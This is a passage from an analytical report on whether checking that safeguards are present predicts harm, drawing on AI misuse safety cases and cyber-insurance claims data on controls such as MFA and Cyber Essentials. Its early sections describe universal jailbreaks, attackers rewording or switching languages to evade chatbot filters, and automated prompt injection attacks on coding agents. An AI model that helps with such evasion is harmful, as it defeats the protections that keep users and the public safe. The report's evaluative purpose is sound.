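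The figure rises if a person learns from each refusal, so that the tenth try is more likely to work than the first, or if someone who finds a working method shares it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the worst case as a universal jailbreak, an easy or automatic rewording that gets any question answered as if the safeguards were absent. After somebody posts one online, the old success rate no longer predicts what the next user can do.

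Account bans have the opposite effect, because they make each further try harder. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase an attacker's chance of detection, and that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target as its automated attacker did. So 63% is probably too high for a user who repeats a request without varying it, and may be too low for a skilled attacker who can open new accounts and choose among many targets. Testers should therefore report success over many tries as well as on one, and say whether they could learn from earlier tries.

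### Other models of control performance

Security analysts have a more elaborate model of the same kind, the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025). They use it to assess the capability, coverage and reliability of controls. (FAIR stands for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method of estimating losses from security failures.) Capability is similar to the detection rate. Coverage is mainly how many of an organisation's systems, processes or threats a control applies to, which can be misleading for AI. Chatbot B's filter, for example, covers 90% of deployments but only 60% of harmful attempts.

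The simpler formula describes a safeguard while it is running and leaves out reliability. The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* multiplies how well a control works in its intended state by the share of the time it is in that state. In its main example, a firewall protects a web application that has a 10% chance of a breach each year. The firewall goes wrong twice a year, and the company checks it every 90 days, so each fault lasts 45 days on average. By this formula, the firewall is in its intended state about 78% of the time, and the chance of a breach falls to about 2%.

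This is a good argument for frequent configuration checks. If the company checked every week, a fault would last three or four days on average, and the chance of a breach would be about 0.2% by the same formula. In FAIR's terms, the check is a control that reduces harm by keeping another control working. But the example assumes that a working firewall stops every attack. If the firewall stopped only half, switching from quarterly to weekly checks would reduce the chance of a breach from about 6% to about 5%.

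FAIR-CAM also distinguishes between controls that all have to work and controls where any one is enough. Detecting an incident requires a log, somebody who reads it, and the ability to tell abnormal activity from normal. The five factors in the formula are likewise all necessary. A company's separate defences are more like alternatives, since a dangerous request fails if either the model refuses it or the filter blocks it. A weak filter matters less if the model reliably refuses such requests, so an auditor who looks only at the filter could underestimate the product's safety.

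FAIR-CAM is not evidence that any control works. *Control Physiology* (2026) describes it as having "so far remained theoretical" and offers a simulation of how controls degrade rather than a comparison with real incidents.

Clymer and colleagues designed their model for AI misuse, and it replaces the fixed hold rate with the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long they take, adding time for each account ban they would have received. The developer then estimates how many real attackers would persist for that long.

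For example, suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and could get ten a day from an unprotected model, which would take 20 days. Getting around the safeguards adds 40 days. If half of would-be attackers are willing to spend 20 days but only a tenth are willing to spend 60, the safeguards stop 80% of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded, even though every request can eventually be answered. A test that recorded only whether testers eventually got through would give these safeguards a score of zero.

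To estimate harm from this, Clymer and colleagues multiply the expected number of attempts per year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. They do this for a world with the protected AI system and for a world without it, then subtract the second estimate from the first. The subtraction deals with part of the displacement problem because it excludes harm that people would have caused anyway.

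Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they assume that causing large-scale harm takes at least two weeks of effort. That may be reasonable for some weapons, but it is wrong for the health chatbot, where a single answer about a lethal dose could be enough, leaving the company no time to ban the user or repair the filter. They acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make for harms that need only a few requests.

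Their full argument for a system's safety requires the developer to show that the safeguards will stay in place and that those in the live product are at least as strong as the ones the testers attacked. Checking the settings helps with both. The developer must also show that the test requests were representative, that the testers were more capable than the expected attackers, and that the estimates of harm were cautious, and checking the settings doesn't help with any of these.

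### What a pass adds to a forecast

A pass changes a forecast only slightly when nearly every company passes. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 companies pass, as in the earlier example, but that the yearly risk of a serious incident is 2% for those that pass and 4% for those that fail. A pass then lowers a company's forecast risk only from 2.1% to 2.0%, while a fail raises it to 4%.

The companies that passed may also differ widely. Suppose every company would have a 4% risk without a filter, the companies that failed have no working filter, and those that passed have a filter like A's or B's. Companies like A would then have a risk of about 1.5%, and companies like B about 3.6%. If 78% of the companies that passed were like A and the rest like B, their average risk would be the 2% in the example.

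In this example, an insurer who already knows that a company passed the check could learn much more from a test that distinguished A from B than from the pass itself. A good result would lower the forecast from 2.0% to 1.5%, and a bad one would raise it to 3.6%, nearly as high as for a company that failed. However, the test would cost more than the check and could misclassify some companies.

### When presence alone should predict harm

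The formula also shows that auditors could reasonably rely on the presence of an effective safeguard if three conditions hold. The safeguard is a uniform product, so detection and enforcement hardly vary; it has full coverage; and the hazard does not adapt, so a blocked harm doesn't come back in another form or by another route. The product of the five factors is then nearly the same wherever the safeguard is present, so a pass means a large and predictable reduction in harm.

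Vaccines come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because doses are standardised and a virus does not deliberately search for ways around them. Automatic emergency braking in cars does too, because an obstacle such as a stationary lorry does not adapt to the braking system.

The same safeguard can be enabled on two AI models and leave one much easier to attack than the other. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 and other models included prompt injection probes, an added safeguard that inspects what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it. With the probes on, an automated attacker succeeded in 4 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, and in 26 of 40 against the older Claude Opus 4.8 running without extended reasoning. An auditor who recorded only "probes enabled" would pass both. At a minimum, the auditor should record which model the safeguard is protecting and how that model is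 running.

Organisations often struggle to apply a safeguard everywhere it is needed. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of research on security controls, suggests that inconsistent rollout may be one reason multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity) protects individual accounts better than whole organisations.

The same review shows that estimates of protection can depend heavily on assuming that attackers don't adapt. It discusses a study of Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme of basic security controls. The researchers picked 200 known software vulnerabilities at random and found that 137 could affect at least one of four imaginary companies. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. According to the review, protection is likely to be much lower in practice, because companies often install fixes late and real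 attackers choose the vulnerabilities that give them the best return for their effort.

Whether a guardrail is enabled should therefore predict accidental harm better than deliberate misuse. If a chatbot tends to give careless answers about doses to people who ask in good faith, a standard output filter on every deployment could prevent a fairly steady share of the resulting injuries, because those users aren't trying to get past it. People who want a forbidden answer will reword their questions, switch languages or go to another chatbot, and how many succeed depends mostly on the detection rate, the hold rate and displacement.

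## Security controls and insurance claims

Criminals who break into company networks look for ways around security controls, much as people reword a question to get past a chatbot's filter. Computer security is therefore a better guide to deliberate misuse of AI than vaccines or car brakes. There are also years of records showing which firms used which controls and which firms then suffered losses. Insurers and insurance brokers hold most of these records.

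Cyber insurers know about both theController controls and the losses at the same firm, because firms have to describe their controls when they apply for insurance and have a strong reason to claim after a costly attack. Insurers also know which firms never claimed, which is necessary for calculating a claim rate. Academic researchers have mostly had to rely on the limited number of incidents that become public. In 2021, the security researcher Daniel Woods and a colleague reviewed the academic studies and concluded that the evidence could not yet show which security measures reduce harm.

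Brokers can see more than a single insurer can, because they arrange cover with many insurers. The broker Marsh gives its clients a questionnaire, the Cyber Self-Assessment, that is also an insurance application. Researchers need data on many firms because serious incidents are uncommon. Woods estimates in Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, a summary of a podcast interview, that about 1,500 of the insurer Coalition's 100,000 customers have an incident each year. At that rate, a researcher following 200 firms would see about three incidents a year.

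The records can also overstate firms' security, because firms fill in the questionnaires themselves and want to be insured. Crawford & Company, which handles insurance claims, warns that some businesses say they have multi-factor authentication (MFA) when they have only partly introduced it or only plan to. *No MFA, No Policy* (Herzenstein, 2026) describes a 2022 case in which a firm had told the insurer Travelers that it used MFA for administrators' access. MFA protected only the firewall, and an attacker got in through an administrator's account. Travelers and the firm agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed.

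Some insurers scan their customers' systems from outside, so they don't have to rely on what a firm says. But a scan covers only internet-facing equipment, such as web and mail servers. Claims also leave out incidents a firm handles itself, and they measure insured losses. If thieves steal patients' records from a hospital, the claim covers the hospital's costs but not necessarily the harm to patients.

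### Eighteen studies of controls and incidents

Woods and Sezaneh Seymour brought much of this evidence together in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*. They included only studies that related controls at real organisations to an outcome that mattered to the organisation, such as an insurance claim. This excluded laboratory results, such as whether an antivirus program detects a particular virus. They found 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, which together measured how 128 variables related to some kind of incident.

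The studies used such different methods that their figures could not be compared directly, so Woods and Seymour grouped similar controls, compared their strength within each study, and identified those that repeatedly came near the top. This gives a rough order of importance, but not an estimate of how many fewer incidents a firm should expect.

The strongest predictor was the organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an outsider could reach and try to exploit, which partly depends on its size. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, such as fraudulent websites. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Comparisons of AI products would face the same problem, because a chatbot with a hundred times as many users will probably have more incidents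 however well its filter works.

Firms can reduce the rest of their attack surface by closing connections they don't need and tightening default settings. How quickly firms installed fixes for known software flaws came second. Coalition found that customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim, and that customers running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to. Claim rates also varied by email supplier. At-Bay, another insurer, reported claims from 0.19% of firms that ran their own Microsoft email servers, 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's.

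The review concludes that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether the firm has it, and that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. The top two findings fit this, since both depend on ongoing work by administrators. But few of the studies directly compared good and bad implementations of the same control, and Woods and Seymour inferred the conclusion largely from which variables were strongest.

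Some of those variables are also yes-or-no facts, such as whether a firm runs unsupported software, which a scanner can often detect. The review includes a survey in which organisations that had adopted six basic measures, including MFA and a strong password policy, were less likely to report an attack in the past year (42% against 80%). So the evidence doesn't rule out simple checks, but it suggests that checks predict more when they measure a system's actual state than when they record that a firm has bought a type of product.

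Scores that combined many indicators usually predicted incidents better than individual settings did. An insurer can use such a score to set a price, but it doesn't show which setting a firm should change.

### Matching questionnaires to claims

The most detailed figures for individual controls come from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the company that owns the broker Marsh. Its analysts matched firms' answers to the Cyber Self-Assessment with a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. They also counted notices, in which a firm tells its insurer about an event that may not lead to a payment. For each question, they calculated a "signal strength":

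Signal strength = share of firms answering "no" that had an incident / share answering "yes" that had one

This is the relative risk turned upside down, so a value of 2 means that firms without the control had incidents twice as often.

Across all industries, 9.6% of firms had an incident during the year. The last two columns of this table are calculated from that figure, the signal strength and the share of firms with the control. This assumes that all three describe the same firms.

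| Control | Signal strength | Firms with it | Incident rate with it | Incident rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening (enforced security settings) | 5.58 | 96% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Privileged access management (limits on administrator rights) | 2.92 | 35% | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| Endpoint detection (software that looks for attacks on laptops and other devices) | 2.23 | 82% | 7.9% | 17.5% |
| MFA (all three questions) | 1.44 | Not given | – | – |

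Hardening has by far the strongest signal, but an insurer learns little from a "yes" about any control that nearly every firm has. A "yes" on hardening lowers the forecast only from 9.6% to 8.1%, while a "yes" on privileged access management lowers it to 4.3%. The figure for hardening is also uncertain. If Marsh McLennan had studied 1,000 firms, only about 40 would have lacked hardening, and about 18 of those would have had incidents. The company did not publish the number of firms or any margins of error.

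Even so, the hardening result is the best evidence here for configuration checks. The question was whether a firm's tools "enforce and redeploy configuration settings", meaning that software restores the approved settings when somebody changes them. The closest equivalent for AI is a guardrail that a central team applies to every application and that individual engineers can't switch off. A one-time inspection of the settings would be a much weaker version of the same idea.

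Signal strength reflects both what a control does and what sort of firm has it, because Marsh McLennan analysed each question separately. For example, aiming to fix critical flaws within a week had a signal strength of 1.57, while aiming to fix the next most serious category within a week had one of 2.19, even though fixing the worst flaws quickly ought to prevent more attacks. A firm that aims to fix even less urgent flaws within a week is probably unusually careful in general.

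Multi-factor authentication (MFA) did surprisingly badly. The questionnaire asked whether a firm required it for all remote logins (signal 1.25), for all administrator accounts (0.85) and for its most sensitive data (0.84). Taken literally, the 0.85 means that firms requiring MFA for administrators had incidents about 18% more often than firms that didn't, but this is more likely to reflect chance or differences between the firms than harm from MFA.

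Firms that answered "yes" to all three questions did better, with a combined signal of 1.44, or about 31% fewer incidents. Marsh McLennan concluded that MFA has a "strong positive impact only when implemented fully". "Strong" overstates the result, since 1.44 was the weakest among the 11 controls that Woods and Seymour compared from the study. Full implementation is a plausible explanation for the difference between 1.44 and the individual results, but without margins of error it is hard to know how reliable that difference is.

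### From having a control to using it fully

By 2025, so many firms had adopted basic security controls that Marsh's questions about whether a firm had them were less useful for telling firms apart. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of firms using endpoint detection had risen from 82% to 91% in two years, and that 90% to 100% of firms said they used MFA. Marsh's analysts therefore looked more closely at how firms used their controls.

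Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with endpoint detection was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those falls compound, a firm that covers every machine is about 27% less likely to be breached than one that covers a quarter of them, even though both would truthfully answer that they have endpoint detection.

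Endpoint software can either report a suspected attack or stop it, just as a content filter can log a message or block it. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), a summary of the Marsh research, reports that firms using the blocking mode were less likely to have a breach, but it gives no figure for the difference.

An auditor could find out both by reading settings. The 2025 results therefore support more detailed configuration checks at least as much as they support testing. For the health chatbot, a more detailed check would record whether the filter is on, what share of traffic passes through it, and whether it is set to block.

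Marsh also found that firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other kinds of MFA. Ordinary MFA often relies on a code or a tap on a phone. An attacker can set up a fake site that passes the victim's password and code to the real one, and then take over the session. Phishing-resistant MFA ties the login to the real site's address, so the fake site can't collect a login that works on the real one.

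Having MFA at all remained a weak signal. High adoption makes a "yes" less informative, but signal strength is a ratio of two rates, and it doesn't fall just because one group is small. Hardening had a signal of 5.58 even though 96% of firms had it. Herzenstein, who writes for a company that sells MFA, is therefore only partly right when he argues that a control nearly everyone reports having can't distinguish between firms, so its signal must fall towards 1. Something other than high adoption must be making firms that say they have MFA look much like those that say they don't.

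### Why MFA protects accounts better than firms

The contrast with data on individual accounts is striking. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts that Microsoft had flagged for suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists went through a sample of logins by hand to establish which accounts attackers had really taken over. Because they could not review every account, the researchers estimated what share of all takeovers the specialists had found, and scaled up:

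Estimated takeovers = confirmed takeovers / estimated share found

They estimated that attackers took control of 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%. Much of that gap comes from the scaling, without which the reduction would be about 91%. The specialists confirmed 15,195 takeovers without MFA and 1,525 with it, and the published totals imply that the two groups of accounts were similar in size.

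A second part of the study doesn't depend on this step. Meyer and colleagues examined 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's authenticator app failed about 1% of the time. This is strong evidence that MFA usually stops someone who has only a stolen password.

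The largest reduction Marsh McLennan found at the level of whole firms is 31%. In an interview, Woods reports a smaller reduction. The summary of that interview in Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls* reports no measurable reduction in risk at the organisational level.

Woods attributes this to gaps in firms' MFA coverage. An account used by a program rather than a person may not support MFA, an old connection may bypass it, or an executive may refuse to enrol. At Microsoft's rates, a firm with 500 accounts would expect about 5 takeovers in five months with no MFA and 0.04 with MFA on every account. If 10 accounts lacked MFA, it would expect about 0.14, more than three times as many as with full coverage but 97% fewer than with none.

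Unless attackers choose accounts at random, gaps can explain the claims data if attackers concentrate on the unprotected accounts or if those accounts are the most valuable. Both are likely, because an attacker needs only one way in, and accounts that run old systems or belong to executives often have wide access. Most takeovers probably don't lead to a claim, since a firm that lost five accounts every five months would otherwise claim constantly. The accounts that matter to an insurer are a small minority, so an average over hundreds of millions of accounts is a poor guide to them.

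Evidence from investigations supports this. Coalition's researchers read forensic reports on ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Around half of the attacks began with a firewall or a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect from outside. In roughly 40% to 60% of those cases, the attackers logged in with stolen passwords where the firm had not enforced MFA. A forensic report traces how a particular attacker got in, which a comparison between firms does not. An auditor of the health chatbot should likewise ask for every way a message can reach the model without passing through the filter.

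Many claims also don't involve a stolen login. MFA doesn't stop an employee from paying a convincing fake invoice, or an attacker from exploiting an unpatched flaw. In Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), 52% of claims for fraudulent transfers began with a compromised email account, so nearly half began some other way. Suppose stolen logins cause 31% of claims at firms without MFA, and MFA stops 99% of them. Total claims would fall by about 31%, which is what Marsh McLennan found. The results for accounts and for firms could then both be correct, even with no gaps in MFA coverage.

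Another possible explanation, noted in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, is that Marsh serves large organisations whose attackers have the resources to get around MFA, for example by hijacking a phone number to receive its text messages. In Google's data on its own accounts, text-message codes blocked all automated attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. Stronger attackers probably explain part of the difference. But if they were the main reason, phishing-resistant MFA should have a large advantage over other kinds, and Marsh found an advantage of only 9%.

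The statistics could also understate a real benefit. Suppose half the firms that say they have MFA have only partly deployed it, and that firms with full MFA have a 5% risk while all others have a 10% risk. The average risk in the "yes" group would then be 7.5%, and the signal (the "no" group's risk divided by the "yes" group's) would be 1.33 instead of 2.

Insurers' decisions distort the figures further. Seymour and Woods (2024), in *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, a presentation to US insurance regulators, point out that once insurers discover that a problem predicts claims, they avoid firms that have it or require them to fix it. The firms without MFA that still get insurance may be those that seemed safe for other reasons. Confounding can also work in the opposite direction. In one study in the review, firms with MFA were less likely to pay a ransom (69% against 81%), although MFA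 does nothing to help a firm recover its files. These firms were probably better run in general, which should make MFA look more protective than it is.

These explanations can all be true at once, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Gaps in coverage and attacks that don't use stolen logins have the most direct support, because investigators find both in individual cases.

### What Resilience's 26% means

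*What nearly five years of claims data reveals about manufacturing cyber risk*, published by the insurer Resilience, attributes about 26% of losses among the insurer's manufacturing clients to misconfigured multi-factor authentication (MFA), and only 8% to having no MFA. "Misconfigured" means that a firm set up MFA badly, didn't enforce it on every account or left ways to bypass it. The claims run from March 2021 to February 2026.

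It would be a mistake to conclude that misconfigured MFA is three times as dangerous as none. A share of losses depends on how many firms are in each group, and Resilience's summary doesn't say. Suppose total losses were $100 million, so that $26 million came from misconfigured MFA and $8 million from missing MFA:

| Clients with misconfigured MFA | Clients with no MFA | Loss per client, misconfigured | Loss per client, none |
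|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | $65,000 | $200,000 |
| 50 | 50 | $520,000 | $160,000 |

Both rows fit the published percentages. In the first, having no MFA costs about three times as much per client as having misconfigured MFA, and in the second the reverse is true. The first row may be more accurate, since insurers now rarely cover firms without MFA. The percentages can mislead in the same way as those from the chickenpox outbreak, in which most of the sick children had been vaccinated.

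The percentages also depend heavily on a few events. Ransomware made up about 12% of the claims but 90% of the losses, and the largest loss, from an attack attributed to a group called BlackCat, came through misconfigured MFA. If that attack cost $20 million of the $26 million, excluding it would leave misconfigured MFA with 7.5% of losses and missing MFA with 10%.

The finding does show that firms can suffer very large losses through gaps in a control they believed they had. The firm that BlackCat attacked would have passed a check that recorded only "MFA: yes". A check that also listed the accounts where MFA was not enforced and the conditions under which users could skip it might well have caught the problem.

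### Who produces the evidence

Nearly everyone who publishes these figures has something to sell. Marsh is paid to arrange insurance and advise on security, and Coalition and Resilience combine insurance with security services. Resilience (2026) lists "cyber risk quantification and transfer" among the controls with the most significant effect on manufacturers' finances, and transferring risk largely means buying insurance.

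Everyone who wrote the Microsoft study worked for Microsoft, and a company is unlikely to publish a study showing that its own product doesn't work. Sophos, a security company, commissioned *Quantifying ROI*, a study of insurance claims from 232 organisations that all had MFA when they were attacked. Because the study includes no organisations that lacked MFA and none that escaped attack, it can't show whether MFA reduces the chance of a claim.

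The review is also connected to the industry. It reports no potential conflict of interest, but by May 2024 Seymour was presenting it on behalf of Coalition, whose claims report is one of the 18 studies. Woods has since become Coalition's principal security researcher. Woods and Seymour openly discuss the problem of commercial evidence, pointing out that insurers did not test whether insurance itself works and that company reports often leave out details of their methods. They also found it reassuring that the best-supported measures were patching and careful configuration, which a firm's own staff can do without buying much.

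Insurers have a financial reason to predict claims accurately, whatever they choose to publish. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, compares the loss ratios (the share of premiums spent on claims) of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. Over eight years, the best-performing quarter of these groups had loss ratios that were on average 29% lower than the market's. The paper argues that accurate pricing can't explain the whole difference, and attributes part of it to the controls that insurers require and the advice they provide. But it also attributes part of it to careful selection of customers, and an insurer that turns away risky firms will pay fewer claims without preventing any attacks.

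## Why the link between controls and incidents is hard to read

The timing of the data can distort these comparisons as badly as an insurer's choice of customers can, usually in the opposite direction. Many firms buy security products because they have just been attacked (reverse causation), so a researcher who records controls after the attack may find more controls at the victims than at other firms.

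Comparing companies with and without a control can be very misleading if some installed it after an incident. Suppose 1,000 companies run chatbots without a content filter, and 100 of them have a serious incident during the year. Afterwards, 60 of those 100 install a filter, and so do 180 of the other 900. An auditor who visits in January and asks about the past year will find that 60 of the 240 companies with a filter had an incident (25%), against 40 of the 760 without one (5.3%). The relative risk is 4.75, even though none of the companies had a filter when the incidents happened.

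### Controls bought after an attack

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 US organisations that had publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. It matched each one with a firm of similar size in the same narrow industry category that had not reported an attack. A commercial database listed which of 507 security products each firm had installed in 2018 and in 2022. The study sorted these products into five functions from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and counted how many functions each firm covered with at least one product.

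| Average number of functions covered | 2018 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked firms | 1.54 | 2.42 | 0.88 |
| Matched firms | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.42 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

In 2022, the victims covered 25% more functions than the other firms, but the 2018 figures show that this gap opened only after the attacks. Someone who had only the 2022 figures might conclude that security products are useless or even attract attackers.

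Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the victims' whole increase of 0.88 to the attacks, but the matched firms' coverage also rose in those years. Their increase of 0.42 stands in for what the victims would have done anyway, and subtracting it leaves 0.46. The same calculation can be written as a regression:

Functions covered = β0 + β1 × attacked + β2 × after + β3 × (attacked × after) + error

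Here "attacked" is 1 for victims and 0 for matched firms, and "after" is 1 for 2022 and 0 for 2018. β1 is the gap between the groups before the attacks, β2 is the general trend, and β3 is the extra change among victims. Hajizada and colleagues estimate β3 at 0.471; the table gives 0.46 because its averages are rounded. The standard error is 0.171, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.81. An increase of 0.471 is roughly equivalent to half the victims each adding one function they would not otherwise have covered.

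The method assumes that without the attacks, both groups would have followed the same trend. Hajizada and colleagues use only one year of data from before the attacks, so they can't check whether the groups were following the same trend until then. They also estimate how attacks affect controls, whereas an auditor wants to know how controls affect attacks. To measure protection with the same method, a researcher would have to compare the change in incidents at firms that adopted a control with the change at firms that didn't.

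The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which follows the same organisations over time, found a similar pattern. Organisations that had suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to have improved their basic controls by the later survey, while those with only minor incidents showed no clear change. Reverse causation may therefore be worst for serious incidents, which matter most.

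The 2018 figures are more useful than the change for judging whether a check predicts harm, because they are in effect a check of each firm's products, made before anyone knew which firms would become victims. They did not distinguish the later victims from the rest. Other measures gave the same result. The later victims had an average of 2.43 security products, and the matched firms had 2.46. Of four core categories, including firewalls and endpoint security, the later victims covered an average of 1.31 and the matched firms 1.41, a difference well within the margin of error.

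This is poor support for counting products, but it doesn't show that the products gave no protection. The true gap in functions covered in 2018 could have been about a quarter of a function in either direction, which is a sixth of the average. The database also records only whether a firm had a product, not how well staff had configured it or whether anyone read its alerts. Hajizada and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some products. It lists antivirus software at only 17.6% of firms, which is hard to believe because Windows includes it. Random omissions of this kind make two groups look more alike than they are. Some of the matched firms may also have suffered attacks that they never disclosed.

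The database classified products differently by 2022, which also weakens comparisons over time. The matched firms' total number of products doubled, from 2.46 to 5.11, while their coverage of the four core categories fell from 1.41 to 1.37. Firms seem unlikely to have bought so many products while giving up firewalls, so part of the change probably comes from the new classification. The new classification leaves the estimate of 0.471 unbiased only if it affected victims and matched firms equally.

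Researchers can avoid most of this problem by recording controls before incidents happen, as an insurer does when a firm applies for a policy. Earlier incidents can still distort the results, though. A firm that bought new controls after an attack in 2019 may still have whatever attracted the attackers when it applies for insurance in 2021. If it is attacked again, its record will show good controls followed by a claim.

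### Where the 92% figure for Cyber Essentials comes from

Recording controls before incidents does not make the link between them easier to interpret if the firms that adopt the controls were already safer. Cyber Essentials, the UK government's certification scheme, covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself, someone at board level signs the answers, and an outside body reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the higher level, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

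The government says that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. Speaking as cyber security minister in October 2024, Clark said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that this figure meant the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security. The figure comes from the insurer that provides free cover with certification, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, written by Anne W for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

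Earlier versions of the figure were lower. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) gave 60% for small and medium-sized firms, and the next year's review gave 80%. By May 2024 the NCSC's chief executive was using 92%, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Cyber Essentials DOES work!*. None of these statements includes the number of claims, the size of the groups or any adjustment for differences between them. If uncertified firms made 50 claims per 10,000 policies, the three figures would mean 20, 10 and 4 claims per 10,000 policies for certified firms. With numbers that small, a few more or fewer claims would change the percentage noticeably.

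The government can't check the 92% figure against its own records. *Cybercrime* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says the government knows which organisations hold certificates but has no data on whether they reported an incident. It then cites the 92% as grounds for confidence in the controls. In an earlier answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, ministers said the government did not hold the number of insurance payouts either, because the policy is a commercial arrangement with IASME, the company that runs the scheme. The science department, DSIT, repeated the 92% in its *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), with a footnote citing the scheme's own web page and statistics on certificates.

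DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) gives the best description of the comparison, for the earlier figure of 80%. The insurer compared 2022 claims from certified organisations with those from uncertified organisations that had the same policy. Using the same policy removes differences in what the insurance covers. But certified organisations get this policy free if they are based in the UK, have a turnover under £20 million and opt in. The uncertified ones must have got it some other way, presumably by buying it.

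That could make a large difference to claims. A firm that pays for cyber insurance may have reason to think it will need the cover, while one that got its policy free with a certificate may forget about it or claim on a better policy instead. The free policy pays up to £25,000, and some organisations told DSIT's researchers that they already had more cover elsewhere. Certified firms could therefore make fewer claims on the free policy even if they suffered as many attacks.

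These effects multiply. Suppose that certified firms are half as likely to suffer an attack for reasons unrelated to the five controls, and that after an attack they are a third as likely to claim on this particular policy. If the controls themselves then prevented 52% of attacks, the combined result would be:

0.5 × 0.33 × 0.48 = 0.08

In this example, which uses invented inputs, certified firms would make 92% fewer claims even though the controls prevented only about half of attacks. Nothing the government has published rules out those inputs.

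### Whether careful firms seek certificates

Certified organisations are unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts their number at just over 31,000 in early 2024, out of more than 5 million eligible. According to DSIT's evaluation, 31% of large private businesses held a certificate, but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff did. Current and former certificate holders rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never held a certificate. Current and former holders also thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without the scheme. DSIT notes that they may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure".

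If that is right, a certificate could be a good guide to which firms have protection, even if the scheme itself changes little. The controls might still work, including at firms that would have installed them without the scheme.

However, 35% of users said they first got a certificate mainly because a government contract required it, which was the most common main reason. A firm that certifies because a customer insists may not be especially careful. Comparing such firms' claims before and after they had to certify with those of similar firms under no such requirement would give much better evidence than the 92% figure. Even then, firms that win government contracts may be better organised than most.

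The evaluation did not measure attacks. The researchers considered this too difficult, because attacks can be rare and organisations don't like to disclose them. Instead they surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, but did not closely match the two groups. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But the organisations that had never held one were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is a poor substitute for a count of attacks.

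Clark also said in the speech that organisations that require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation, published the same day, only 8% of users said they had noticed a reduction in incidents since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers, while 35% had not noticed one and 57% found it too difficult to say.

### Self-assessment and independent testing

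Comparing claims under basic and Plus certificates would give direct evidence of the value of testing, because both levels require the same controls and differ only in how those controls are verified. The published claims figures don't separate the two levels. The insurer should have enough firms to separate them, since 9,905 of the 31,294 organisations certified in the year to February 2024 also held Plus. The result would still need adjusting for organisation size, because large organisations make up 17% of Plus certificates and 11% of basic ones.

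IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) comes closest to reporting an outcome for Cyber Essentials Plus. It quotes the wealth manager St James's Place, which requires Plus across its network of partner firms and reports a fall of around 80% in security incidents. This is one company's statement about its own network, with no comparison group, and incidents might have fallen as much with the basic certificate.

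One of the evaluation's case studies suggests that testing finds faults that self-assessment misses. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, judged in its self-assessment that it already met around 90% of the requirements. When it moved up to Plus, the outside assessment found problems that its staff could then fix. Nobody knows whether any of these problems would have led to an attack.

### What the controls could stop in theory

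The simulation of Cyber Essentials by Such and colleagues (2019) avoids selection, because it doesn't compare real certified firms with uncertified ones. DSIT's evaluation splits the 98.5% described earlier into the 69% of relevant vulnerabilities that the controls fully mitigated and the 29% that they partly mitigated. If a partial mitigation counts as half, the total is about 84%.

Real companies are likely to get less protection than this. An earlier study by the same group, in 2015, found that the controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities. Without the controls, none were mitigated, but few real firms are that exposed. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of UK businesses said they followed the scheme's requirements in all five areas, far more than the share that held certificates.

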